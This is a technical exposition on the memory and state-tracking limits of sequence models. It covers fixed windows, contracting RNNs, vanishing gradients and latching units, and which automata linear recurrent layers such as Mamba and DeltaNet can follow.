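Even a randomly generated source can be hard to predict from a window. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023), in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed*, generated machines with random transitions and probabilities and up to about 3,000 states. With a window of 15 symbols, the excess loss was still about 0.29 bits, while the entropy rate was about 0.72 bits. They calculated that any predictor limited to a window of reasonable length must guess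 the next symbol wrong at least about 60 percent more often than an ideal predictor, which is wrong about a quarter of the time.

Networks with a state did only a little better. The best one in the experiments, an LSTM with 110 units, still made roughly 50 percent more errors than the ideal predictor. To match the ideal predictor, an LSTM has to learn an update that tracks several hundred states, and this one evidently did not.

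### Shakespeare and the Linux kernel

In 2015 Andrej Karpathy published a popular blog post with samples of text that LSTMs had generated one character at a time, including imitation Shakespeare and imitation source code. Yoav Goldberg thought many readers were impressed by the wrong samples. For comparison, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, he built a character n-gram table in about 30 lines of Python and sampled text from it, with no correction for contexts missing from the training text.

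Trained on Shakespeare, the table produced nonsense with a context of two characters. With four, its output already read like English, and Goldberg judged that with seven or ten (about two short words) it was about as good as the LSTM's.

Goldberg then trained the same program on the source code of the Linux kernel. A context of 10 characters gave junk, and 15 gave code that partly made sense but jumped abruptly from one thing to another. At 20, the code looked good locally, but the indentation and brackets still went wrong. A closing bracket may have to match one that opened hundreds of characters earlier, which is outside the 20-character context. Karpathy's LSTM samples had correct nesting and indentation, which impressed Goldberg, provided that Karpathy had not picked out the best samples.

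Goldberg also described fixing the table by adding an input that records whether a bracket is open. That input is a hand-made state. He pointed out that a person has to think of it and build it, while the LSTM seemed to have learned it on its own.

The demonstration is informal, since Goldberg compared samples by eye and did not measure loss. It is still a good illustration of the even process at a larger scale. Most characters in a program depend on the few before them, so a model that ignores nesting can have a low average loss and still write code that does not compile.

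### Scoring the symbols that need a state

The gap in average loss can therefore be small even when the source involves a function that the window cannot compute. Sharan and colleagues consider average error a sensible measure for financial forecasting and for reading scanned text, where their theorem supports using simple models. But for tasks that depend on remembering distant events, they think the theorem shows a weakness in the measure, because a model with no long-range memory can score well on it.

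Average loss can also hide errors in models with access to the whole text. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied transformers that copy strings of bits. They proved that if a transformer with standard position encodings copies arbitrarily long pieces of some sequence with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. Their experiments compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's outputs on the two became nearly identical, so it got the final 1 wrong. One wrong bit adds only a limited amount to the total loss, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the string grows.

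Sharan and colleagues suggested scoring models only at chosen steps, so that a model gets no credit for the easy ones. LongPPL, a later measure for language models, similarly computes the loss only on tokens whose prediction depends on distant context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that in several studies the average loss over all tokens of long texts failed to track how well models understood those texts, and that LongPPL tracked it closely.

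For the even process, the right steps to test are those that follow a run of 1s longer than the window. On these steps the window's excess loss is about a quarter of a bit or more, however long the window is, while the one-bit machine's is zero. To find out which of the two a trained model resembles, a tester has to supply such runs deliberately, because at $\kappa = 40$ they occur only about once every million symbols in ordinary data.

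## Recurrent networks that amount to fixed-window models

Some recurrent networks carry a state through the whole sequence but still compute, to within a small error, a function of a fixed number of recent inputs. This happens when the update is a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. The effect of a distant input then shrinks until it barely affects the output.

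### Why a contracting network forgets

An update $s$ is a contraction if there is a number $\lambda < 1$ such that, for every input $x$ and any two states $h$ and $h'$,

$$\|s(h, x) - s(h', x)\| \le \lambda \,\|h - h'\|.$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each side measures a distance between two states. Two histories can begin differently but end in the same $n$ inputs. If their states are a distance $d$ apart when the shared inputs begin, they are at most $\lambda d$ apart after the first shared input, $\lambda^2 d$ after the second and $\lambda^n d$ after the last.

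Suppose a state has 512 entries between 0 and 1. Two such states are at most $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ apart. If each shared input multiplies the distance between them by at most $\lambda = 0.9$, then any 74 consecutive shared inputs bring them within 0.01 of each other, whatever came before.

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, turn this argument into a window length. They compare the network with a truncated copy that starts from the zero state $k$ steps before each output, so the copy is a fixed-window function of order $k$. Their proof assumes that no input is larger than $B_x$, that changing the input by one unit moves the new state by at most $L_x$, and that a zero state with a zero input stays at zero. It has three steps:

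1. Each update shrinks the old state by the factor $\lambda$ or more and adds at most $L_x B_x$. The state therefore never grows beyond $L_x B_x(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots) = L_x B_x/(1-\lambda)$.
2. When the copy starts from zero, the full network's state is at most that far away from it.
3. Both then read the same $k$ inputs, which reduces the distance to at most $\lambda^k L_x B_x/(1-\lambda)$.

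The distance is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\!\left(\frac{L_x B_x}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

If the readout changes by at most $L_f$ for each unit of change in the state, the two outputs differ by at most $L_f\,\varepsilon$.

The leaky sum $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$ is a simple example. It is the exponentially weighted average from earlier without the scaling, and $\lambda$ is now the weight on the old state. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, then $L_x = B_x = 1$, and an error of 0.01 requires these windows:

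| $\lambda$ | Window $k$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 |
| 1 (the running sum) | none |

No shorter window would work for this function, because after a long history of 1s the truncated copy is missing $\lambda^k + \lambda^{k+1} + \cdots = \lambda^k/(1-\lambda)$, which equals the bound. The proof fails at $\lambda = 1$ because the state can grow without limit and shared inputs no longer reduce the distance between two states. The leaky sum has a window for every $\lambda$ below 1, but at 0.999 the window is so long that the function behaves much like a running sum on sequences of a few thousand steps.

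### Exact and approximate windows

Contraction limits how much old inputs affect the state but doesn't always erase them. The base-4 code that stored a whole binary history in one number is itself a contraction, with $\lambda = 1/4$. An input from 20 steps back changes that number by less than a trillionth. A readout with a limited slope therefore gives nearly the same output whatever that input was, but a readout with no limit on its slope can still recover the input if the arithmetic is exact. This is why the window for the output depends on $L_f$.

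On a real computer, a contraction can give an exact window if the rounded update is also a contraction. Two different states can't be closer than some smallest distance, so they become identical once the bound on their distance, $\lambda^n d$, falls below it. Rounding can break this. For example, if a computer stores the leaky sum with $\lambda = 0.9$ in whole numbers, a state of 4 with an input of 0 updates to 3.6, which rounds back to 4. The states 4 and 0 both stay unchanged while the input is 0, so rounding gives the network a lasting memory that its formula does not have.

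A network can also compute a fixed-window function without contracting at every step. One example is a network whose state is a buffer of the last three inputs. If two buffers differ only in the newest entry and then receive the same inputs, they stay equally far apart for two steps and become identical at the third. A single update is therefore not a contraction, but three updates in a row make any two states identical. This is why it is useful to check whether a block of $r$ steps contracts, even if a single step does not.

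### Small weights

The slope of $\sigma$ in the plain network $h_t = \sigma(Ux_t + Vh_{t-1})$ is at most 1/4 if $\sigma$ is the logistic function and at most 1 if it is tanh. The update is therefore a contraction if $V$ stretches every vector by a factor of less than 4 for the logistic function, or less than 1 for tanh. In a logistic network with 512 units, it is enough that every weight in $V$ is smaller than 1/128 in absolute value.

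Hammer and Tiño (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved that contracting networks are nearly equivalent to definite memory machines, which compute fixed-window functions. For any contracting network and any allowed error, some definite memory machine matches the network to within that error on sequences of any length. Conversely, every definite memory machine can be simulated by some contracting network.

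The base-4 code shows how the converse can work for binary inputs. The first $\kappa$ digits of the state encode the last $\kappa$ inputs, and gaps separate the states for different windows, so a readout can give each window any output. The gaps can be as small as $4^{-\kappa}$, so keeping the update's weights small requires a readout slope of about $4^\kappa$, or roughly a million for a window of ten.

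Engineers usually start training from small random weights, so a plain recurrent network often starts close to a fixed-window function and gains a longer memory only if training moves it away from that function. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén call this a Markovian bias in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, and report that predictors built from untrained networks did about as well as variable-order Markov models of similar size.

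The bias helps learning. Hammer and Tiňo show that if $\lambda$ is fixed in advance, a known number of training examples is enough to bring the error on new data close to the training error, whatever the source of the data. Recurrent networks in general have no such guarantee if their numbers can have unlimited precision. For a finite alphabet, Tiňo and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds because a fixed $\lambda$ and a limit on the readout's slope together fix the window length, and only finitely many yes/no functions of a fixed window exist.

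### Stable networks on real tasks

Miller and Hardt call a contracting network stable, and they tested how much performance a network loses when it is constrained to be stable. They trained a plain tanh network and an LSTM, each with one recurrent layer, on four tasks: predicting the next chord in Bach chorales, labelling the words of airline queries, predicting the next word on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), and predicting the next character on the Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text). They chose the settings that worked best for the unconstrained networks, all of which were unstable. They then trained again with the same settings, moving the weights back into the stable range after every training step.

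| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales (loss, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries (F1 score, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character (bits, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

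Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a choice among 100 equally likely words. Requiring stability had almost no effect on the plain networks' loss. It did not increase the LSTMs' loss on the chorales, but it added 0.24 bits per word and half a bit per character on the language tasks. The stable LSTM predicts characters no better than the stable plain network, so the constraint removed the LSTM's whole advantage on that task, although Miller and Hardt describe these gaps as small.

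To guarantee a contraction in the LSTM, Miller and Hardt kept the forget gate at or below 0.64, so a cell entry that the network doesn't rewrite falls to about 1 percent of its value within ten steps. The constrained LSTM reached a perplexity of 113, which suggests that most of what an LSTM can predict in this text depends on the last few words.

Reports differ on the size of the gap between ordinary and stable LSTMs. In *When recurrent models don't need to be recurrent*, Miller (2018) gave perplexities of 92.3 and 95.1 for the two and described them as equal. The 2019 figures are further apart, and a later test supports them. In *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) measured perplexities of 99.2 for an ordinary LSTM and 118.8 for a stable one.

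Miller and Hardt argue that the gap comes from an overly strict condition, which has to hold for every possible input and every pair of states. They therefore searched the unconstrained LSTMs for the two states that moved apart the most, using only inputs from the training data. By this measure, the character model contracts over blocks of about 80 steps and the word model over blocks of about 100. They conclude that the unconstrained language models are also stable on real text, though with a longer memory than the constrained ones.

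This evidence is limited because the search climbs from 20 random points and can miss the worst pair of states. A block may also contract distances only slightly. If 80 steps reduced distances by only 10 percent, reducing them a thousandfold would take 66 blocks, or 5,280 characters.

In a separate test, Miller and Hardt limited the unconstrained word and music models to windows of different lengths. Performance stopped improving once the window was moderately long, which is more direct evidence that a fixed window is enough. However, the test measures average performance, which is little affected by rare symbols that can only be predicted with a state carried from before the window.

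### Can feed-forward networks replace trained recurrent ones?

From these results, Miller and Hardt conjecture that feed-forward networks, meaning networks that compute each output from a finite window, can always approximate the recurrent networks that people train in practice. Miller suggests two possible reasons. Truncated training may be unable to teach patterns much longer than the pieces of sequence it uses, or, more provocatively, gradient descent may be unable to train any model that has a long-term memory.

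The experiments do not distinguish between these reasons, because Miller and Hardt trained their language models on pieces of 35 words or 150 characters. A network might end up with a short memory simply because it never gets a training signal from further back.

Their theory covers training without truncation. If the update stays a contraction throughout training and the window grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, the full network and its truncated copy end up with nearly the same weights. The proof also requires the step size to shrink in proportion to $1/t$, which is faster than usual. The bound failed when they trained small random systems with constant step sizes.

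The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to count a's and b's is evidence against the more provocative explanation. A window model would need a window of more than 500 symbols to match the LSTM's accuracy on long strings, but the longest training string had 200 symbols.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the conjecture on tasks that need a lasting memory. In one, a sequence contains two important symbols, each p or q, within its first 49 positions, and the rest are distractors. At the end, the network has to name the two symbols in order. There are four possible answers, so guessing scores 0.25. The researchers compared an ordinary LSTM, a stable LSTM and an orthogonal network, whose matrix $V$ preserves the length of every vector and so corresponds roughly to $\lambda = 1$.

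| Sequence length | LSTM | Stable LSTM | Orthogonal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.999 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.970 |

At length 200 the stable LSTM does no better than guessing, while the other two solve the task. The ordinary LSTM is unreliable, though. It fails at length 300, and even in a setting where it usually learns quickly, it fails completely from a different random start.

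In their second task, the input is one constant number and the output must be a sine wave whose frequency depends on that number. A contraction with a constant input always settles at a single point, so its output stops changing. The stable LSTM ended with a mean squared error of 0.49. A network that always outputs 0 would score about 0.5, the average square of a sine wave of height 1. The ordinary LSTM reached 0.0048.

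The two sides agree on more than it seems, because the tasks that Ribeiro and colleagues built require a long memory, while in ordinary text a long memory improves only some of the predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues propose a further explanation for the stable model's good results on language. During training the model receives the true previous word, but when it generates text it receives its own last output. That feedback acts as an extra state, so a network that contracts during training may still have a lasting memory when it generates text. This could affect generated text, but it can't explain the perplexities, because a perplexity test also supplies the true words.

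Miller and Hardt do not conclude that recurrent networks would be unnecessary if their conjecture were true. Writing out a truncated recurrent network with a window of $k$ as a feed-forward network multiplies the number of weights by $k$, unless the layers share them. The recurrent form may also make some patterns easier to learn.

### Vanishing gradients

Tang and Glass derived a sign of a fixed window that can be measured in a trained network. If the output depends only on the last $\kappa$ inputs, changing an older input does not change the output, so the gradient of the output with respect to every older input is exactly zero. A network with a nonzero gradient with respect to an input 100 steps back is therefore not a function of the last 100 inputs. Tang and Glass used this to compare LSTMs trained in different ways.

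In a contracting network, the gradients with respect to old inputs are small but need not be zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-n}$ is the product of $n$ one-step derivatives. Each has size at most $\lambda$, so the product has size at most $\lambda^n$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, this bound is about 0.005 after 50 steps and 0.00003 after 100. Hochreiter analysed this decay as an obstacle to training, because the error signal shrinks as it goes back through time and learning a long dependency therefore takes far too long.

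Miller and Hardt found vanishing gradients in their unconstrained language models too, though the gradients vanished more slowly in the LSTMs than in the plain recurrent networks. They took this as further evidence that those models are effectively stable. Tang and Glass point out, however, that vanishing gradients are only a necessary condition for a fixed window. A network can have them and still remember something indefinitely.

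### A unit that remembers with no gradient

One recurrent unit is enough to show this:

$$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + u\,x_t), \qquad u = 5,$$

where each input is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the state starts at 0 and the input is 1. The state jumps to 0.9999, and if zeros follow, it moves to 0.995 and stays there. An input of −1 then sends it to −0.965, and further zeros take it to −0.995. The sign of the state is therefore always the sign of the last input that was not 0. With a for 1, c for −1 and b for 0, this is the function "last symbol other than b", which has no fixed order.

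But the gradient shrinks to almost nothing within a few steps. With an input of 0, the slope of the update is $3(1 - h^2)$, where $h$ is the new state. At $h = 0.995$, the slope is about 0.03, so two steps multiply the gradient by less than 0.001, and five steps by about 0.00000002. On ordinary sequences, a test of gradients to inputs 20 steps back would not distinguish this network from a function with a short window.

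The test fails because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. Changing an old input from 1 to 0.99 has no lasting effect, but changing it from 1 to −1 reverses the state for as long as zeros follow. As the first input increases from −1 to 1, the state many steps later increases from −0.995 to 0.995, so the gradient averaged over that range is about 1 however many steps have passed. Nearly all of that average comes from a narrow range of inputs around 0, where the sign of the later state changes, and an input of exactly 1 or −1 is never in that range.

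*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) analysed units of this type and called storing a bit this way latching. Any tanh unit with a weight above 1 on its own past state has two stable values, one positive and one negative. Each weight has a threshold, and inputs below it cannot change the sign, however long they last. For a weight of 3, the threshold on the input multiplied by $u$ is about 1.30. Small noise therefore leaves the sign unchanged, but an input of 1 or −1, which contributes 5 or −5, can change it.

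### One resting point or several

The latch contracts near each of its stable values but not everywhere. Its slope is below 1 when the new state is above 0.82 or below −0.82. Near 0 the slope is close to 3, so nearby states move apart. With zero input, states at 0.01 and −0.01 reach 0.99 and −0.99 in six steps.

If an update contracts everywhere, any two states merge, and for a constant input there is only one resting point. If it contracts only around several stable points, two states near the same point merge, but two states near different points stay apart, so the network can store that distinction indefinitely. In the terms used for definite languages, the input 0 permutes the two states "positive" and "negative" because it leaves both unchanged, so no fixed window is enough.

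A network can retain information indefinitely without its state settling at a fixed point. The push-button light alternates between ON and OFF as long as the input is 1, so a network that computes parity must keep two states apart while swapping them at each of these steps. No contraction can do this, because a swap leaves the distance between the two states unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues proved that gradients vanish whenever this kind of robust storage works. If the state stays well inside the region where an attractor (a stable point or cycle) pulls it in, its derivative with respect to the starting state goes to zero over time. Outside that region, small disturbances grow and can push the state towards the wrong attractor. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) extends the point to any number of stable states. It also suggests that networks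 with such memories may need other learning signals, such as added noise, to learn a new task.

This makes training harder. In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues gave a single unit three adjustable inputs followed by random noise, and trained it to hold one of two values until the end of the sequence. The unit's recurrent weight started at 1.25, so it could already latch, and training only had to find the inputs that would set it. Training succeeded less often on longer sequences, and almost never on very long ones.

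Orthogonal networks avoid this problem. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, these networks solved the symbol task with a cloud of resting points that moved during training, and no points appeared or disappeared. In *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) likewise found that recurrent networks can learn behaviour that does not fit the 1994 analysis, and that the learning rate strongly affects whether a network learns long dependencies.

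## Which state updates linear recurrent networks can carry out

The recurrent layers in recent language models, such as Mamba, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, update their state without the squashing function that gave the tanh latch its two stable values. They use a linear recurrence:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t.$$

The layer computes the transition matrix $A_t$ and the vector $b_t$ from its current input only. Both can depend nonlinearly on that input, and the readout can also be nonlinear, but the old state enters the update only through multiplication by $A_t$. In DeltaNet the state is a matrix, and each of its rows follows this rule. An LSTM does not fit this form because its gates depend on the previous hidden vector.

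### Why designers use linear updates

Two linear steps in a row make one step of the same kind:

$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

Combining two steps gives another step with one matrix and one vector, and the result is the same however neighbouring steps are grouped. A computer can therefore combine steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4 and so on all at once, then combine the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. A million steps take 20 rounds, and about 20 more rounds compute the states in between. An LSTM can't be computed this way because combining two of its steps gives a more complicated function than a single step, so a GPU has to finish each step before it starts the next.

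This makes training much faster. *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017) cites evidence that linear networks reach similar accuracy to nonlinear ones on many tasks in a fraction of the training time. In the tests in Santoni's *Yggdrasil* (2026), LSTMs and GRUs solved all five state-tracking tasks but had to train one step at a time. None of the established parallel architectures solved all five.

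Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, compare how many rounds of computation each architecture needs on ideal parallel hardware. Ignoring constant factors, a transformer needs 16 to 20 rounds for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, and a linear recurrent network needs at most about three times as many. A nonlinear recurrent network probably needs 256 to 400, even if the numbers it stores grow only as long as a counter's.

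A nonlinear recurrent network can solve the following problem, but a linear one probably can't. The input lists one-way links between numbered points, such as 1→4, 2→3 and 4→7, in order of their starting points, with at most one link from each point. The network must decide whether the links lead from one given point to another. A nonlinear network can store the current point and jump whenever a link starts there. No known method solves this problem in far fewer than the square of $\log n$ rounds, and the conjecture that none exists is unproved. If the conjecture is true, no linear recurrent network can solve the problem, because every linear network runs in far fewer rounds. Merrill and colleagues trained several models on graphs of up to 100 points and tested them on up to 300. The nonlinear network stayed almost perfect, while DeltaNet, Mamba and a transformer degraded substantially.

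The points in that problem have no highest number, so no finite automaton can solve it. For finite automata, linearity costs nothing by itself. Write state $i$ as a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Every input symbol then corresponds to a matrix that moves the 1 to its next position. For the push-button light, the matrices are

$$A(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

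The limits come from how many numbers the layer must compute for each matrix. One head's keys in Olmo Hybrid have 96 entries. At that width, a full matrix has 9,216 numbers, and the layer would have to compute a new matrix for every token. Mamba uses diagonal matrices, which need only 96 numbers. DeltaNet builds its matrix from a vector of 96 numbers and a single number for the strength of the update.

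### Parity needs a sign change and counting to three needs a rotation

The eigenvalues of a matrix show what it does to stored information. A number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ if $A$ multiplies vectors in some direction by $\lambda$.

| Eigenvalue | Effect on the stored value at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | erases it |
| between 0 and 1 | shrinks it, as in the leaky sum |
| 1 | keeps it |
| −1 | reverses its sign |
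| a pair of complex numbers of size 1 | rotates two stored values into each other |

Parity has a linear update with a single number as its state:

$$h_t = (1 - 2x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 1.$$

The transition is 1 when the input is 0 and −1 when the input is 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes to −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 means the number of 1s is odd. The state is always 1 or −1, so the update works at any length on any ordinary computer.

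The −1 is essential. Suppose a network reads nothing but 1s, so that its update is $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b$ at every step, with $a \ge 0$. Subtracting one step from the next gives

$$h_{t+1} - h_t = a\,(h_t - h_{t-1}).$$

Once the state increases, it can never decrease. It therefore approaches a limit or grows to the largest value its number format can hold, and in finite precision it stops changing in both cases. Parity has to alternate forever, so the state cannot track it. Extra layers don't help, because once one layer settles, the layer above receives a constant input and settles too. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for transition matrices in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. Under an assumption about rounding that turned out to matter, a linear network of any depth can compute parity only if at least one of these matrices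 has a negative or complex eigenvalue.

Counting modulo 3 needs more than a negative number. On a run of 1s the state has to return to its starting value after three steps, so a single number would need $a^3 = 1$, and the only real solution is 1. In two dimensions, a rotation by 120 degrees works:

$$A(1) = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

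From (1, 0) the state moves to (−0.5, 0.87), then to (−0.5, −0.87) and back to (1, 0). Since $\sqrt3/2$ has infinitely many digits, rounding errors could build up. A matrix that shifts a 1 around three positions has the same two complex eigenvalues and avoids rounding errors because it contains only 0s and 1s.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that is not a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, either in one transition matrix or in a product of several. Powers of two don't require them because layers can work like the digits of a binary counter. One layer tracks parity, and the layer above reverses the sign of its state whenever the count becomes even. Together, the two signs give the count modulo 4.

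### Four levels of state tracking

Parity and counting belong to a larger ranking of problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts every problem that a finite automaton can solve into four classes and illustrates each class with a kind of variable assignment in a program. Each class in the table contains the ones above it.

| Class | Program line | Example |
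|---|---|---|
| Write-once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | Has an a occurred? |
| Star-free (aperiodic) | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Last symbol other than b |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5`, wrapping around at a maximum | Parity |
| General finite | `x, y = y, x` | Positions of five shuffled cups |

In a write-once problem, once the combined effect of the inputs has changed, no later input can restore it. In a star-free problem, for every string $w$ there is an $n$ such that reading $w$ $n$ times has the same effect as reading it $n+1$ times. Parity is not star-free, because reading one more $1$ always changes the parity. The name "star-free" comes from regular expressions, which can describe these languages without the star that stands for unlimited repetition, if they may also use "not".

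The classes come from a theorem Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965, which states that every finite automaton can be broken into a cascade of simple machines. Each machine reads the input and the states of the machines below it. Write-once problems need only switches that stay on. Star-free problems need flip-flops, which store one of two values until an input sets the other. Soluble problems add counters modulo a prime number. General problems may also need groups of permutations that no cascade of counters can simulate.

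Tracking swaps of two variables is the same as computing parity. Tracking the order of three cups takes a parity bit and a counter modulo 3 whose direction depends on that bit, so the group of shuffles is soluble. The group is also soluble for four cups, but not for five or more.

Fixed-window functions do not match any of these classes. They are all star-free, because after $\kappa$ repetitions of a string, one more repetition leaves the last $\kappa$ symbols the same. But no fixed window can determine whether an a has occurred, which is a write-once problem. The other three classes contain the write-once problems, so no window length covers any of the four. Conversely, "the last symbol was a" needs a window of one symbol but is not write-once, because after an a, reading a b and then another a restores the earlier state.

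Linear recurrent networks can easily represent a window of recent inputs. The base-4 code that packs a binary history into one number is a linear recurrence with a transition of 1/4, and its leading digits are the most recent inputs. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) proves that the family of linear networks that includes Mamba can represent any n-gram model with arbitrarily small error. It also shows how limits on the eigenvalues control the window's length.

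### Non-negative diagonal transitions

A flip-flop needs only transitions of 0 and 1. For "last symbol other than b" over the alphabet a, b, c, the update is

$$h \leftarrow 0 \cdot h + 1 \text{ on a}, \qquad h \leftarrow 0 \cdot h - 1 \text{ on c}, \qquad h \leftarrow 1 \cdot h + 0 \text{ on b}.$$

A stack of layers can form a cascade of flip-flops without any negative transitions. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that networks with non-negative diagonal transitions can recognise every star-free language. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) explains that, under certain restrictions, these networks recognise no other regular languages.

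The upper limit follows from the argument about parity. With a diagonal matrix, each entry of the state is updated separately as $a \cdot h + b$, and if $a \ge 0$, a larger old value never leads to a smaller new one. Rounding preserves this property as long as it never reverses the order of two numbers. When the network reads the same string $w$ repeatedly, each entry therefore moves in one direction until it stops. A language that is not star-free has a string for which one more repetition always matters, but once the state stops changing, the network can't detect another repetition.

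Arithmetic that wraps large values around to 0 does not preserve the order of numbers. Nowak and colleagues show that the same diagonal network cannot count modulo any number in floating point but can compute parity with unsigned integers.

A layer that applies the same matrix at every step can track whether the step number is even, which a diagonal fixed-precision network cannot do. Alsmann and colleagues do this with matrices that shift a 1 around a circle of positions. However, they conjecture that such layers cannot implement a flip-flop, which keeps a value until a new one arrives, because that requires a transition that depends on the input.

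One layer isn't always enough, even for a write-once problem. To output the first symbol of a string at every later step, a layer has to store an a at step 1 and ignore an a at step 2, although its transition matrix is the same both times. A full matrix could do this by mapping both "nothing yet" and "a" to "a". But that matrix would also map (1, 1, 0) to the longer vector (0, 2, 0), and the transitions of Mamba and DeltaNet never lengthen a vector. Santoni proves that a single layer of non-lengthening transitions with finitely many reachable states cannot solve this problem. Two layers can solve it if the lower one signals whether the current step is the first.

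### Reflections and permutations

DeltaNet's transitions are not diagonal. In the form that Olmo Hybrid uses, with a key $k$ of length 1, the transition matrix is

$$A = I - 2\beta\, k k^\top, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

The matrix multiplies the part of the state that lies along $k$ by $1 - 2\beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Exact recall used $\beta = 1/2$, which erases that part. Setting $\beta = 0$ keeps it, and $\beta = 1$ reverses it, which is called a Householder reflection. The original DeltaNet had no factor of 2, so its eigenvalues lay between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues proposed adding the factor, and for Mamba they replaced each transition $s$ between 0 and 1 with $2s - 1$. Neither change requires more computation.

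A reflection can swap two entries of the state. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta = 1$,

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the matrix for pressing the light's button. Any rearrangement of $n$ objects takes at most $n - 1$ swaps, so a product of $n - 1$ reflections can carry it out. Grazzi and colleagues show that if every input symbol permutes an automaton's states, one layer with enough reflections per step can follow the automaton. To reach every regular language, they use the Krohn–Rhodes cascade. Each layer handles one machine, and when a symbol resets that machine, the layer erases the whole state and writes the new one. In the worst case the number of layers doubles with each additional state of the automaton, though they conjecture that far fewer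 are enough.

Experiments with Mamba and DeltaNet support the theory. Grazzi and colleagues trained both on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. Scores are scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each is the best of three runs.

| Model and eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
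| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Both models solve parity once they are allowed negative eigenvalues. Only DeltaNet comes close on modular arithmetic, which requires counting to numbers that aren't powers of two. When the task was to track the order of five objects and the inputs were only swaps, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range learned it fully, while five layers of the original version generalised only slightly beyond the training length. The wider range also lowered the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on code and mathematics.

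### One reflection per token

DeltaNet applies only one reflection per token, and applying the same reflection twice changes nothing, so a single layer can't count modulo 3 on a run of identical symbols. But two different reflections in a row make a rotation. A lower layer can track whether the step number is odd or even, and the layer above can use this to alternate between two reflections, which rotates its state by a fixed angle every two steps. Ordinary text can also help because it often spreads one update over several tokens. In "3+2+4", each addition takes two tokens, so the layer can apply two reflections for it.

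Merrill and colleagues use four layers to extend this idea to every automaton. They cut the input into blocks of $m$ tokens. There are finitely many possible blocks, and the combined effect of each is one matrix, which they factor in advance into simple updates that DeltaNet can apply one at a time. The lower three layers track the position in the block and the last $2m$ tokens, and look up which simple update comes next. While the network reads one block, the fourth layer applies the updates for the previous one. The fourth layer's state therefore lags slightly behind the input, but the readout can account for the missing updates using the recent tokens. Apart from the position counter, the lower layers need to store only a window of recent tokens, and the fourth layer carries everything older.

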